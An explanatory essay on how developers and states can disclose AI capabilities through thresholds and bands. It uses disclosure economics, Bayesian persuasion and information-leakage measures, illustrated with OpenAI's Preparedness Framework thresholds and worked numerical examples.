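# Disclosing AI capabilities by thresholds and bands: how to design such a signal and how to judge one

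## What coarse disclosure is and what it is for

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy. This means OpenAI believes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

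An announcement of this kind is a coarse disclosure, a statement that reveals only which of a few ranges a capability lies in. A developer or state that has tested an AI system can choose how much to reveal. It can stay silent, or it can answer a single yes-or-no question, usually whether the system has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of ability defined before the test. It can also place the system in one of several bands, much as a school turns exam marks into letter grades, or publish everything it has, including individual scores. Real announcements tend to fall between these options. OpenAI, for example, added a few chosen results to its "yes" and left the fuller account for a later document.

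Grossman (1981) gave these choices a common form in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. A seller whose product has quality *q* states that *q* lies in a set *D* of possible qualities. If the seller cannot lie, *D* must contain *q*, but it may contain other qualities too. Silence means *D* contains every possible quality, and full disclosure means it contains only *q*. A "yes" at threshold *t* is the set of all qualities from *t* upwards, and a band is the set of qualities between two cutoffs. The larger the set, the less a listener learns from the statement itself, though a shrewd listener may learn more from the seller's choice of statement.

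The case for disclosing something between nothing and full results is clearest for models that no outsider can use. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, points out that companies keep leading models internal for months before release, and that OpenAI at the time had a model with gold-medal skill in mathematics that it would not release for months. This secrecy prevents policymakers from seeing what such systems do, but it also protects the systems from competitors and thieves. The commentary calls for more transparency that preserves this protection, through required disclosures to government and earlier government testing. A public statement that a system has passed a certain level is a cruder way to serve the same purpose.

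### Sender, receiver and rival

Suppose a developer has built a model that is weak, middling or strong, and outsiders think the three equally likely. A government agency wants to buy the use of it. To the agency a weak model is worth nothing, a middling one $6 million and a strong one $9 million, and it pays whatever it expects the model to be worth. The developer is the sender and the agency is the receiver. A competing developer, the rival, hears everything the agency hears and would like to know how far behind it is. (Receiver and rival can be the same party, as when one state makes an announcement to another.)

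Each party's prior is what it believes before the developer speaks. Here the prior is one third for each level, and based on it the agency would pay $5 million. Suppose the developer says "at least middling" and the agency, for now, takes this at face value. The agency rules out "weak" and splits its belief evenly between the other two levels. This new belief is its posterior, and its offer rises to $7.5 million. The rival's probability that it faces a strong model also rises, from one third to one half. If the developer had said "strong" and proved it, the rival would be certain.

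Whether the agency should believe the words depends on what evidence or penalties back them. Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make and that nobody can check. Grossman's example is a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. A weak developer can say "strong" as easily as a strong one can, so the agency has little reason to move from $5 million unless the two sides' interests overlap.

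In other cases, the receiver can check the disclosure. If a seller states that a box holds ten oranges, the buyer can count them afterwards, and the seller can back the claim with a warranty. A checkable statement may still be vague. In Grossman's terms, a seller whose diamond weighs one ounce tells the truth when he says it weighs at least half an ounce.

A sender can also commit to a disclosure rule before it knows the result, meaning that it cannot change the rule afterwards. Suppose the developer binds itself, before testing, to publish only "at least middling" or "below middling". After a strong result it would want to say so but could not, so the agency can read "at least middling" as covering both middling and strong results and pay $7.5 million. Economists call the choice of the best such rule information design, or Bayesian persuasion. Bergemann and Morris, in *Information Design*,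 trace the second name to a 2011 paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow and list the disclosure of school grades among the applications.

Commitment does not raise the developer's average earnings in this example. Across the three levels, the developer earns $0, $7.5 million and $7.5 million under the coarse rule and $0, $6 million and $9 million under full disclosure, and both average $5 million. A coarse rule benefits the developer only if the situation has some other feature, such as a receiver who acts once its belief passes a threshold, or a rival who also hears the disclosure.

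### Why silence unravels

Without the commitment, the agency can still check whatever the developer chooses to show, but the developer decides how much to show after seeing the result.

If developers at all three levels stay silent, the agency offers each of them $5 million. A developer with a strong model can do better by proving that its model is worth $9 million, so it discloses. The agency then knows that any silent developer has a weak or middling model, and it lowers its offer to $3 million. A developer with a middling model now does better by proving that its model is worth $6 million. Only developers with weak models stay silent, and the agency offers them nothing. This process, in which the audience treats silence as bad news until nearly everyone discloses, is called unravelling.

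The same reasoning applies to coarse statements. If the developer says "at least middling", the agency reasons that a developer with a strong model would have said "strong" and received $9 million instead of $7.5 million. It concludes that the model is middling and pays $6 million. Grossman gives the example of a box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller labels it as holding at least six, the buyer can infer that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. In Milgrom's (1981) *Good News and Bad News*, a buyer told that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard similarly concludes that it does not exceed the standard by much.

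Adding more levels makes the chain longer but doesn't stop it. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, use the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will assume the rest average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 has reason to reveal theirs too. The students who remain silent then average 2.45, and the process repeats. In general, suppose the audience values anyone who stays silent at *P*. Everyone worth more than *P* then discloses, so the silent group consists of people worth *P* or less, and its average is below *P* unless *P* is the lowest possible value.

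Threshold announcements will not last under these premises. Any sender with better news than the bare minimum will give the details, and the audience will assume that a sender who does not has the worst news consistent with the announcement. Milgrom proves that the salesman in his model discloses everything relevant in every equilibrium where the buyer must draw a conclusion from each report and act on it.

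But Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he calls an extreme form of checking. He also considers a case where the buyer can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* pieces of data. The salesman then reports the *k* most favourable, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. The same assumption is probably reasonable when reading a page of selected test scores.

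### Where the unravelling stops

Outside the model, people keep plenty back. The classic explanation is Verrecchia's, from 1983: disclosure costs something. The cost may lie in producing and verifying the information, or in what a competitor does with it. As Smith sets the model out, a sender with news worth *x* discloses only if *x* reaches a cut-off *T*, and *T* solves

*T* − *c* = the average of *x* among those below *T*,

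where *c* is the cost. The left side is what a sender exactly at the cut-off keeps after paying to disclose, and the right side is what it gets by staying quiet. On the grade scale the average below *T* is (2.0 + *T*)/2, so *T* comes to 2.0 + 2*c*. If revealing a grade costs a student the equivalent of 0.3 points, those below 2.6 stay silent, employers value them at 2.3, and nobody wants to switch. At a cost of a full point or more, no one speaks at all.

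Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites Verrecchia's related result that the cut-off for disclosure falls as information becomes more precise, because withholding precise news harms the sender more. A developer with noisy test results can therefore withhold them more safely than one with precise results.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news even when releasing it would not change the firm's future earnings. One answer, which Smith presents as the second standard way to break the unravelling, is that the audience cannot tell whether the sender has anything to disclose. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer in the example never finished its tests and cannot prove it. Of every six developers, three are untested and worth $5 million on average, and one each is weak, middling and strong. The middling and strong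 developers disclose as before. The weak one now stays silent along with the three untested ones, and the agency, unable to tell the four apart, values each one's model at $3.75 million. The weak developer collects this sum for a worthless model, partly at the expense of the honest developers with nothing to report. If the agency instead believes that only one developer in ten is untested, it values a silent developer's model at only $1.25 million.

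*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* applies the same logic to a test that is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces high quality, keeps quiet about low quality, and lets the buyer think the test was inconclusive. This case is relevant to AI because AI evaluations are often inconclusive.

In Dye's model, the cut-off for disclosure always lies below the prior average, so only worse-than-average news stays hidden. If disclosure is costly enough, good news can stay hidden too. An observer who discovers that a developer held back an impressive result should therefore suspect a disclosure cost. Smith's rule of thumb is to explain silence by disclosure costs when managers clearly have the information, and by Dye's model when outsiders cannot know whether the information exists, as with clinical trials. Frontier AI seems to need both explanations. Once a company sells a model, everyone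 assumes the company has tested it. When outsiders have never heard of a model, they cannot know whether test results exist, so that case is closer to clinical trials.

In both models, anyone who discloses anything discloses everything, so neither quite produces a coarse statement. For that, the cost of disclosure has to rise with the detail. Suppose there are the same three levels and every developer has been tested, but proving "strong" means showing material worth $4 million to the rival, while proving "at least middling" reveals nothing of value. Full proof would leave the strong developer with $5 million, whereas even a suspicious agency would pay $6 million for "at least middling". The strong developer therefore stops there, and because the agency knows that it would, the price settles at $7.5 million. The weak developer gains nothing by staying silent, because anyone who could have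 proved "at least middling" for free would have done so. The agency therefore learns whether a developer is at least middling, but can't tell the middling from the strong.

All this assumes that the agency can check the bare statement without seeing the details, which is the hard part in practice. It also assumes that the rival's reaction is a loss, which is not always true. Smith separates news that leads competitors to produce less, which a firm is glad to release, from news that attracts them, such as evidence of strong demand for a common product. A report of a technical advance could do either, depending on whether it discourages rivals or convinces them that the advance is possible.

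### A warning that is also a boast

Developers' safety policies already define thresholds that such statements can use. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the associated risks before it releases a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

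The thresholds depend more on judgement than on measurement. One way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. "Many" is not defined, so the pass mark, the point where the announced answer changes from no to yes, has no number. OpenAI based its finding on Astra on a mixture of benchmarks and expert assessments.

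The scale has also become coarser, losing the Low and Medium levels of an earlier version. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, grants that one could call those levels non-functional, since every decent model was going to be at least Medium. But it objects to their removal because they helped outsiders think about how far along the scale a model was. With two thresholds left, a model just short of High looks the same as one far below it.

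A developer that says its model has crossed one of these lines is warning that the model is dangerous, but also saying that it is very good at something difficult. OpenAI did both in its announcement. It explained that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and would limit access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities, and it called the model a significant advance on its predecessor. Customers, investors or generals may hear mostly the second message, which gives a developer a reason to overstate what its model can do. The duties that come with crossing a line give it a reason to understate, as does the attention of regulators and of anyone who might want to steal the model.

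This mixture of motives undermines the unravelling argument. In Grossman's and Milgrom's accounts, the buyer can assume the worst about a silent seller because everyone agrees which way is worse. Suppose that in the three-level example strong developers keep quiet, at any price the agency might offer, because they fear the duties, and weak ones keep quiet because they have nothing to show. The middling developer still discloses, and the agency values each silent developer at the average of $4.5 million, which is too low for the strong ones and too high for the weak ones. Smith notes a milder version of the problem, in which some managers do not care about the price and so make silence harder to interpret.

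The value of a coarse signal therefore depends on how credible it is and how much it leaks. Credibility is how far the signal moves the receiver's beliefs towards the sender's claim, given that the sender might gain from overstating or understating the truth. Leakage is how much the signal improves what a rival knows or can do. It is hard to increase credibility without also increasing leakage, because the most convincing evidence is often the most useful to copy. For example, a working attack on a hardened browser would persuade nearly any doubter, but the doubter could then use it.

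## Choosing where to draw the line

Suppose for now that the sender cannot depart from its disclosure rule, its tests make no mistakes and no rival is listening. The sender still has to choose the rule. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how it should choose, starting with a courtroom example.

### The prosecutor's investigation

A prosecutor wants a judge to convict. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, but the judge knows his method, and he must by law report the full result.

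Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always finds the truth leads to a conviction in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, so a flagged defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, and the judge convicts all 60. She does so knowing that only 30 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

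The prosecutor can't get any more convictions this way. If the investigation flagged one more innocent person, the chance that a flagged defendant is guilty would drop to 49%, and the judge would acquit all 61. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) describes the extreme case, in which a prosecutor who claims guilt every time gives the judge no information, so she relies on her prior and acquits.

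The judge's beliefs obey one constraint: her posteriors, weighted by how often she reaches each of them, must average to her prior. Here she ends up at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in 40, which averages to 30%. (If she expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already.) Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayesian reasoning imposes no other limit. For any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, there is an investigation that produces it. If the judge is to hold a certain belief with frequency *τ*, the result that leads to it must turn up for innocent defendants with probability

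(innocence under that belief × *τ*) / (innocence under the prior),

and likewise for guilty ones. For the flag this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or three in seven.

So the prosecutor can choose the posteriors directly and work out the investigation afterwards. His payoff can be plotted against the judge's belief in guilt, and it is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on. If a signal leads the judge to one of two beliefs, the prosecutor's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those two points on the graph. The best he can do is the greatest height any such line reaches at the prior.

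Repeating this for every possible prior traces out the concave envelope, the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below the payoff. It looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. In the courtroom example, the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, the conviction rate above. A signal helps the sender only where the envelope lies above the payoff. At a prior of 0.5 or more the two coincide, because the judge would convict anyway, so the prosecutor gains nothing by investigating. Economists call this method concavification.

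The investigation that wins the prosecutor the most convictions leaves the judge certain that the people she acquits are innocent, but only barely willing to convict the others. If she sometimes acquitted guilty people, he could gain convictions by having the investigation flag them too. If she were more than barely willing to convict the people it flags, he could gain convictions by adding some innocent people to that group.

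Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. When two messages lead to the same action, the sender can merge them and the receiver will still take that action. If the receiver has only a yes-or-no decision, a yes-or-no announcement is enough.

### A pass mark at 0.4

Capability is usually a matter of degree, so we can measure it on a scale from 0 to 1. A state has built an AI system and wants a concession from another state, the receiver, in a negotiation. Before any announcement, both states think every level on the scale is equally likely. The receiver will concede if it expects the capability to be at least 0.7. We call this level its bar.

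If the sender says nothing, the receiver expects 0.5 and refuses. If the sender publishes the exact capability, the receiver concedes whenever it is 0.7 or more, which happens 30% of the time. If the sender instead announces only whether the system has reached a pass mark *t*, then after a "yes" the receiver expects the midpoint between *t* and 1, (1 + *t*)/2. This reaches 0.7 when *t* is 0.4. Systems pass that mark 60% of the time, so the sender gets its concession twice as often as it would by publishing the exact capability.

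No other rule wins a concession more often. To win one with frequency *p*, the sender's best option is to say "yes" only for the top share *p* of the scale, where the average is 1 − *p*/2. That average falls below 0.7 once *p* exceeds 0.6.

The table compares several rules. Its last column assumes that the value to the receiver of conceding is the system's true capability minus 0.7, so conceding to a system with capability below 0.7 is a loss.

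| Rule | Receiver expects after "yes" | Concessions | Receiver's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | no announcement | 0% | 0 |
| Pass mark 0.38 | 0.69 | 0% | 0 |
| Pass mark 0.40 | 0.70 | 60% | 0 |
| Pass mark 0.55 | 0.775 | 45% | 0.034 |
| Pass mark 0.70 | 0.85 | 30% | 0.045 |
| Full disclosure | exact value | 30% | 0.045 |

With the mark at 0.4, the sender takes the whole benefit. Half of the concessions go to systems between 0.4 and 0.7, and the receiver would regret these if it learned the truth. The other half go to systems above 0.7, and the receiver's gains on them exactly cancel its losses on the first half. The receiver knows the rule and its expectation is right on average, but it does no better than if the sender had stayed silent.

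A single line at 0.7, though coarse, serves the receiver as well as full disclosure, because the receiver only needs to know which side of 0.7 the system is on. The two parties disagree only about where between 0.4 and 0.7 the line should go.

Kamenica and Gentzkow analyse a firm that faces the same problem. A car salesman who tells some customers that a model isn't right for them becomes more credible to the rest, ideally just credible enough that they buy. Likewise, the "yes" at 0.4 is persuasive only because the sender says "no" 40% of the time.

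In their version, redrawing the graph with expected capability along the bottom and reading the envelope at 0.5 gives only an upper bound of 0.5/0.7, or 71%. A signal could reach that bound only if every system that received a "no" had a capability of exactly zero, but the systems that fail at 0.4 have an average capability of 0.2. *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) characterises which sets of averages a signal can produce. Roughly, a signal can average capabilities together but cannot spread them further apart than they were to begin with.

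### When a coarse rule is the best one

The pass mark does well here because the receiver's response jumps at 0.7. With a smoother response the answer can change.

Suppose the sender's payoff depends only on the capability that the receiver expects. Under silence, that expectation is always 0.5. Under any disclosure rule, the receiver sometimes expects more and sometimes less, but the average is still 0.5. The sender gains from this variation if its payoff is convex, meaning that each further rise in the expectation is worth more than the last, as in a market where the leader gets most of the customers. If the payoff is the square of the expected capability, the average payoff is 0.25 under silence, 0.31 with the pass mark at 0.4 and 0.33 under full disclosure. The pass mark gives a lower payoff than full disclosure because pooling systems together removes some of the variation.

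A concave payoff, where each further rise is worth less, reverses the order. A state that mainly wants others to take it seriously might have one, because the first signs of competence earn it most of that respect. If the payoff is the square root of the expected capability, silence yields 0.71, the pass mark 0.68 and full disclosure 0.67. If the payoff is linear, every rule yields the same amount, which is why the developer gained nothing from commitment when the agency paid what it expected the model to be worth.

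Either curve leads to an extreme, full disclosure or none. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate this with an interest group that commissions a study to sway a politician, who will adopt whatever policy she then expects to be best. The group's preferred policy depends partly on the facts, with weight *α*, and partly on a fixed position of its own. If *α* is above one half, the group should commission a study that reveals everything, and if *α* is below one half, it should commission no study. A partly revealing study is never better than both. Real industry-funded studies often seem slanted, so Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that their audience may not be fully rational, or that the sponsors can't commit to reporting the results honestly. It is reasonable to suspect the same when a developer releases a vague claim and nothing about the situation explains why vagueness would benefit the developer.

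Pooling becomes attractive again when the payoff is convex in one region and concave in another. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022), in *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, derive such a payoff from a receiver who keeps its bar private. The sender's payoff is then the probability that the bar lies at or below the expected capability. If bars cluster around one typical value, this probability rises slowly at first, steeply near that value and slowly again above it, so its graph is S-shaped. A sender with an S-shaped payoff should reveal exact values below some cut-off and pool everything above it. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that such a policy is optimal for every prior if and only if the payoff is S-shaped.

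At the low end, few receivers will concede, whatever the sender discloses. Separating a 0.3 from a 0.1 still helps the sender, because the 0.3 gains more of the lenient receivers than the 0.1 loses by being identified. At the high end, nearly every receiver is already willing to concede. Proving that a system is at 0.95 adds little, so the sender does better to group its strongest systems with middling ones and raise the group's average.

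The cut-off balances two effects. Raising it slightly takes the weakest systems out of the pool, and they lose because the receiver now sees them as they are. The rest gain because the pool's average goes up. If *V* is the sender's payoff, *c* the cut-off and *m* the average of the pool, an interior optimum satisfies

*V*(*m*) − *V*(*c*) = *V′*(*m*) × (*m* − *c*),

with the loss per removed system on the left and the gain to the others on the right.

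In the running example, suppose the sender knows only that the bar is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8, with every value equally likely. A "yes" at the old mark of 0.4 still makes the receiver expect 0.7, but that meets the bar only half the time, so the chance of a concession falls from 60% to 30%. Raising the mark to 0.6 increases the expectation to 0.8, which meets the bar wherever it lies in that range, and the sender gets a concession 40% of the time.

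*The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion* (Dworczak and Martini, 2019) offers a way to confirm that no rule beats 40%. It treats the sender as a consumer buying beliefs at market prices. Each expected capability has a price, and the prices must form a convex curve that never falls below the sender's payoff. Pooling replaces several capabilities with their average, and on a convex curve the price of an average is never more than the average price. No rule can therefore achieve more than the average price over the original scale. Here a suitable price is zero up to 0.6 and (*m* − 0.6)/0.2 above it. Its average is exactly 0.4, which the pass mark at 0.6 achieves.

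*On Monotone Persuasion* (Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) cites a result by Dworczak and Martini that, on a continuous scale, a rule made only of bands and exact values is best as long as no stretch of the payoff goes from concave to convex and back to concave. Payoffs with such a stretch can call for other kinds of rules. They arise when the audience is polarised, with one cluster of low bars and another of high ones. If the sender must still keep its labels in order, it should pool the two ends of the scale and reveal the middle, use a single line, or disclose nothing. The wider the prior spreads towards the extremes, the more the choice narrows to the last two options.

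Their paper also deals with scales that have only a few levels. The prosecutor's scale had two, guilty and innocent, so he flagged some innocent people at random. Without the randomness, he could have won convictions against at most 30% of defendants. A developer can hardly announce that it decided at random whether its model passed. On a fine scale it doesn't need randomness, because it can put the line exactly where the average comes out right. With only a few levels, the line has to fall between two of them, and the developer may lose much of the benefit.

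These results all apply only when the average is all that matters. *Persuasion and Matching* notes that economists understand the general case far less well. A government that prepares for the worst case cares about the top of the range rather than its middle, so it would respond to a pass mark differently.

### What the receiver already believes

A pass mark at 0.4 leaves the receiver exactly on the edge, so small changes in what it believes can tip it into refusing.

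A sceptical receiver thinks low capabilities are likelier than high ones. If its prior falls in a straight line from a peak at zero capability to nothing at 1, it expects a capability of one third. After a "yes" at mark *t* it expects (1 + 2*t*)/3, which reaches 0.7 only when *t* is 0.55. With the mark there, the sender, which still thinks every value equally likely, expects to win a concession 45% of the time, while the receiver expects to make one only 20% of the time.

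Disagreement of this kind can also help the sender. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example in which a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose value may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the value he expects. He expects 1.7, while the politician expects only 1.1, and each knows that the other disagrees. She expects that revealing the true value would lower his effort. But she can run a pilot study that shows only whether the value is exactly 1.5. If it isn't, his expectation rises to 1.83. She thinks this result is 90% likely and he thinks it is 60% likely, so she expects the study to raise his effort to 1.8 on average. If they shared a prior, no study could raise his expected effort.

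Now suppose the two states share the original prior, but the receiver's agents have tried the system once, on a task where the chance of success equals the system's capability. The sender doesn't know the result. If the system failed, the receiver has the same beliefs as the sceptic, so only a mark of 0.55 or more will persuade it. If the system succeeded, a mark of 0.25 is enough.

At the old mark of 0.4, the receiver therefore concedes only if the system passed and the trial succeeded, which happens 42% of the time instead of 60%. The sender has two better options. It can raise the line to 0.55, where every receiver that hears "yes" concedes, which happens 45% of the time. Or it can lower the line to 0.25, where the receiver concedes only if the trial also succeeded, which happens 47% of the time. The receiver would much prefer the stricter line of 0.55, where it gains 0.034 on average,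 as in the table. At 0.25, a receiver that has seen a success expects exactly 0.7, so it again gains nothing, despite seeing the trial result.

When receivers have private information like this, the best rule may not be a line. *Optimal Disclosure of Information to a Privately Informed Receiver* (2021) shows that the best signal may group systems into nested pools. In this example, the sender could use one label for systems between 0.57 and 0.90, and a second label for those between 0.35 and 0.57 together with those above 0.90. The first would persuade every receiver and the second only those that had seen a success, for an overall persuasion rate of about 53%. But the best systems would share a label with mediocre ones, while merely good systems got a more persuasive label. *On Monotone Persuasion* gives a similar reason for studying rules that keep labels in order, which is that a bank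 regulator may be unable to use a stress test that scores weaker banks higher. A developer would probably find out-of-order labels just as hard to defend, and keeping them in order lowers the persuasion rate by about six percentage points here.

The receiver may also not know where the line is. Suppose it thinks the pass mark is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5. Systems pass a lax test more often than a strict one, so a "yes" is evidence that the mark is 0.3. The receiver now puts the odds at seven to five in favour of the lower mark and expects a capability of 0.69. It refuses, although a "yes" at a known mark of 0.4, the average of the two, would have been just good enough. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a similar guess, because it refers to "many" hardened systems without defining "many". A secret mark also gives the sender a reason to lower it, which raises the question of whether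 anyone can hold the sender to its rule.

### One line or several, lax or strict

A second line can be useful if the receiver has a second decision to make. Suppose the receiver can also make a larger concession, which it grants if it expects at least 0.9, and which is worth *v* times as much to the sender as the smaller one. The sender can put an upper line at 0.8, so that the top band averages 0.9, and a lower line at 0.6, so that the next band averages 0.7. Each band contains 20% of systems. This is worth 0.2*v* + 0.2 to the sender, compared with 0.6 from the single line at 0.4, so the second line benefits the sender only if *v* is greater than 2. *v* has to be this large because the strongest systems, once they have their own band, no longer raise the average of the band below. The lower line therefore has to move up from 0.4 to 0.6, and systems between those values lose the concession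 they would get with a single line.

The thresholds in OpenAI's policy roughly fit this pattern. High and Critical each trigger their own safeguards, whereas the removed Low and Medium levels seem to have had no comparable decision attached. The main reason to provide finer detail is that the audience includes many receivers with different bars. In the S-shaped case, that detail belongs below the line rather than above it.

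How strict a line should be depends first on how hard the receiver is to persuade. With a known bar *b* above 0.5, the best mark in the running example is 2*b* − 1, so it rises from 0.2 for a bar of 0.6 to 0.6 for a bar of 0.8. If the bar is 0.5 or lower, the sender should say nothing. Kolotilin and colleagues prove more generally that senders with S-shaped payoffs reveal less to receivers who are easier to persuade. In an earlier version, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2019) also state that a sender hides more when it is surer of the receiver's preferences.

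Few senders will know their audience that well, and a sender that isn't sure of the receiver's bar or prior should usually err on the strict side. A mark of 0.42, slightly stricter than necessary, still wins concessions 58% of the time, while a mark of 0.38 wins none because a "yes" no longer meets the receiver's bar. The lax mark at 0.25 was an exception, and it worked only because the sender knew how good the receiver's intelligence was.

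A receiver with any bargaining power will also push the line up, since it prefers 0.7. A line at 0.55, halfway between the two parties' preferred positions, gives the sender its concession 45% of the time, which preserves half of its advantage over full disclosure. The receiver gets three quarters of what full disclosure would give it, because raising the line first excludes the weakest systems, where conceding would have harmed it most.

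## Measuring what a signal gives away to a rival

The last section assumed that no rival was listening. Suppose a rival now hears whether the state's system has reached the pass mark of 0.4, which was just strict enough to persuade the receiver. As before, every capability from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the announcement. Computer scientists who study how programs leak secrets have several ways of measuring a leak, and these can give very different answers even for a yes-or-no announcement, so it is not enough to say that the rival has learned one bit.

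### Three measures of the same leak

The oldest measure is Shannon entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The leak is the listener's uncertainty before the announcement minus its average uncertainty afterwards. If the disclosure rule involves no randomness, this equals the entropy of the announcement itself. A "yes" comes up 60% of the time here, so the leak is

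0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits.

Geoffrey Smith showed in 2009 that this measure can mislead, using examples reproduced in Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025). The secret is a number 32 binary digits long. One program publishes the entire number if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise publishes only a 1. Another program always publishes the last five digits. By Shannon's measure the first program leaks about 4.2 bits and the second leaks 5, so the second looks worse. But someone who sees the output can guess the secret correctly at least one time in eight with the first program, compared with one time in 134 million with the second.

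Smith's alternative, min-entropy leakage, measures how much an announcement improves a listener's chance of guessing the secret in one try. The leak in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the announcement multiplies that chance. It is about 29 bits for the first program and 5 for the second.

To apply this to capability, divide the scale into 100 equal steps. Before the announcement, the rival has a 1% chance of naming the right step. A "yes" leaves 60 steps and a "no" leaves 40, so the chance afterwards averages 0.6 × 1/60 + 0.4 × 1/40, or 2%. This doubling is a leak of one bit. Smith proves that when all values are equally likely and the rule isn't random, the leak depends only on the number of possible announcements. A line at 0.99 therefore also leaks one bit by this measure, although the rival hears "no" 99% of the time and learns almost nothing from it.

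Neither measure gives credit for a near miss. A rival that estimates the capability at 0.71 when it is 0.70 has guessed the wrong step, but the error will hardly affect its plans. In *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012) account for near misses by specifying how much the listener benefits from each guess. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) also describes the reverse approach, which defines uncertainty as the listener's expected loss when it acts as well as it can. The leak is then how much the signal reduces that loss.

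Suppose the rival's loss is the square of its error. Its best guess is the middle of whatever range remains, and its expected squared error is the width of the range squared, divided by 12. Before the announcement this is 1/12, or 0.083. Afterwards it is

0.6 × 0.6²/12 + 0.4 × 0.4²/12 = 0.023,

which is 72% lower. With four equal bands, each is 0.25 wide, and the expected squared error falls to 0.25²/12, or 0.005, a cut of about 94%.

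| Disclosure | Shannon leak, bits | Chance of naming the right step | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 1% | 0% |
| Line at 0.99 | 0.08 | 2% | 3% |
| Line at 0.4 | 0.97 | 2% | 72% |
| Four equal bands | 2 | 4% | 94% |
| Exact step below 0.6, one pool above | 4.5 | 61% | 94% |
| Exact step | 6.6 | 100% | 100% |

Announcing a pass mark result reveals only one bit, about 15% of the bits in the exact step, but it removes 72% of the rival's squared error. Counting bits therefore understates the leak. The first bit removes the most error because it rules out the largest mistakes. Each time the sender doubles the number of equal bands, three quarters of the remaining squared error goes away, so each later bit removes less than the one before.

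(Squaring does make the fall look larger. In plain terms the rival's typical error drops from 0.29 to 0.15, which is a little under half.)

The fifth row of the table is a pooling rule, the kind that suits a sender with an S-shaped payoff. It carries more than twice as many bits as four equal bands and reduces the squared error by the same amount. But the two rules leak information about different systems. The pooling rule identifies every weak system exactly and leaves a wide range for the strong ones. A sender that mainly wants to hide how strong its best systems are should therefore prefer the pooling rule, even though it carries more bits.

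### A leak depends on who is listening

Squared error is only a proxy for what the rival will do with the information. Suppose the rival knows its own capability is 0.5 and needs to decide whether it is ahead of the sender. Without an announcement, it would be wrong half the time. After a "no" at 0.4, it knows that it is ahead. After a "yes", it assumes that it is behind, which is wrong one time in six. Its overall error rate falls from 50% to 10%.

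The announcement doesn't help a rival at 0.2 judge whether it is ahead or behind. Without it, the rival assumes that it is behind and is wrong 20% of the time. A "yes" confirms that assumption and a "no" leaves the rival with even odds, so it is still wrong 20% of the time overall. A rival at 0.8 assumes that it is ahead, and it is also wrong 20% of the time with or without the announcement. The announcement improves this judgment only for rivals between 0.2 and 0.7, even though every rival receives the same 0.97 bits.

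The average leak can also hide how much a particular answer reveals. With the threshold at 0.99, a "yes" is rare, but it gives the rival 6.6 bits and narrows the capability to within a hundredth. A developer that announces the first model to pass a very high threshold may be in this position. It should consider how much the answer it is about to give would reveal, as well as the average over all possible answers.

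The rival's existing beliefs matter just as much. A developer gives away little by confirming what the rival already suspects. If the rival was 95% sure that the system would pass, a "yes" carries only 0.07 bits, whereas a "no" would carry 4.3 bits. Repeated questions and the dates of announcements leak further information, which a measure applied to one announcement at a time misses.

### Feasibility, direction and method

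All of these figures treat the secret as a single number, the system's capability. A rival usually wants to know other things too, such as whether a capability is possible, where to look for it and how to build it.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) sorts the ways true information can cause harm. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. He notes that just showing that something is possible, as with a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to replicate it. An attention hazard comes from pointing to one possibility among many, even one that is already public. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a pathogen.

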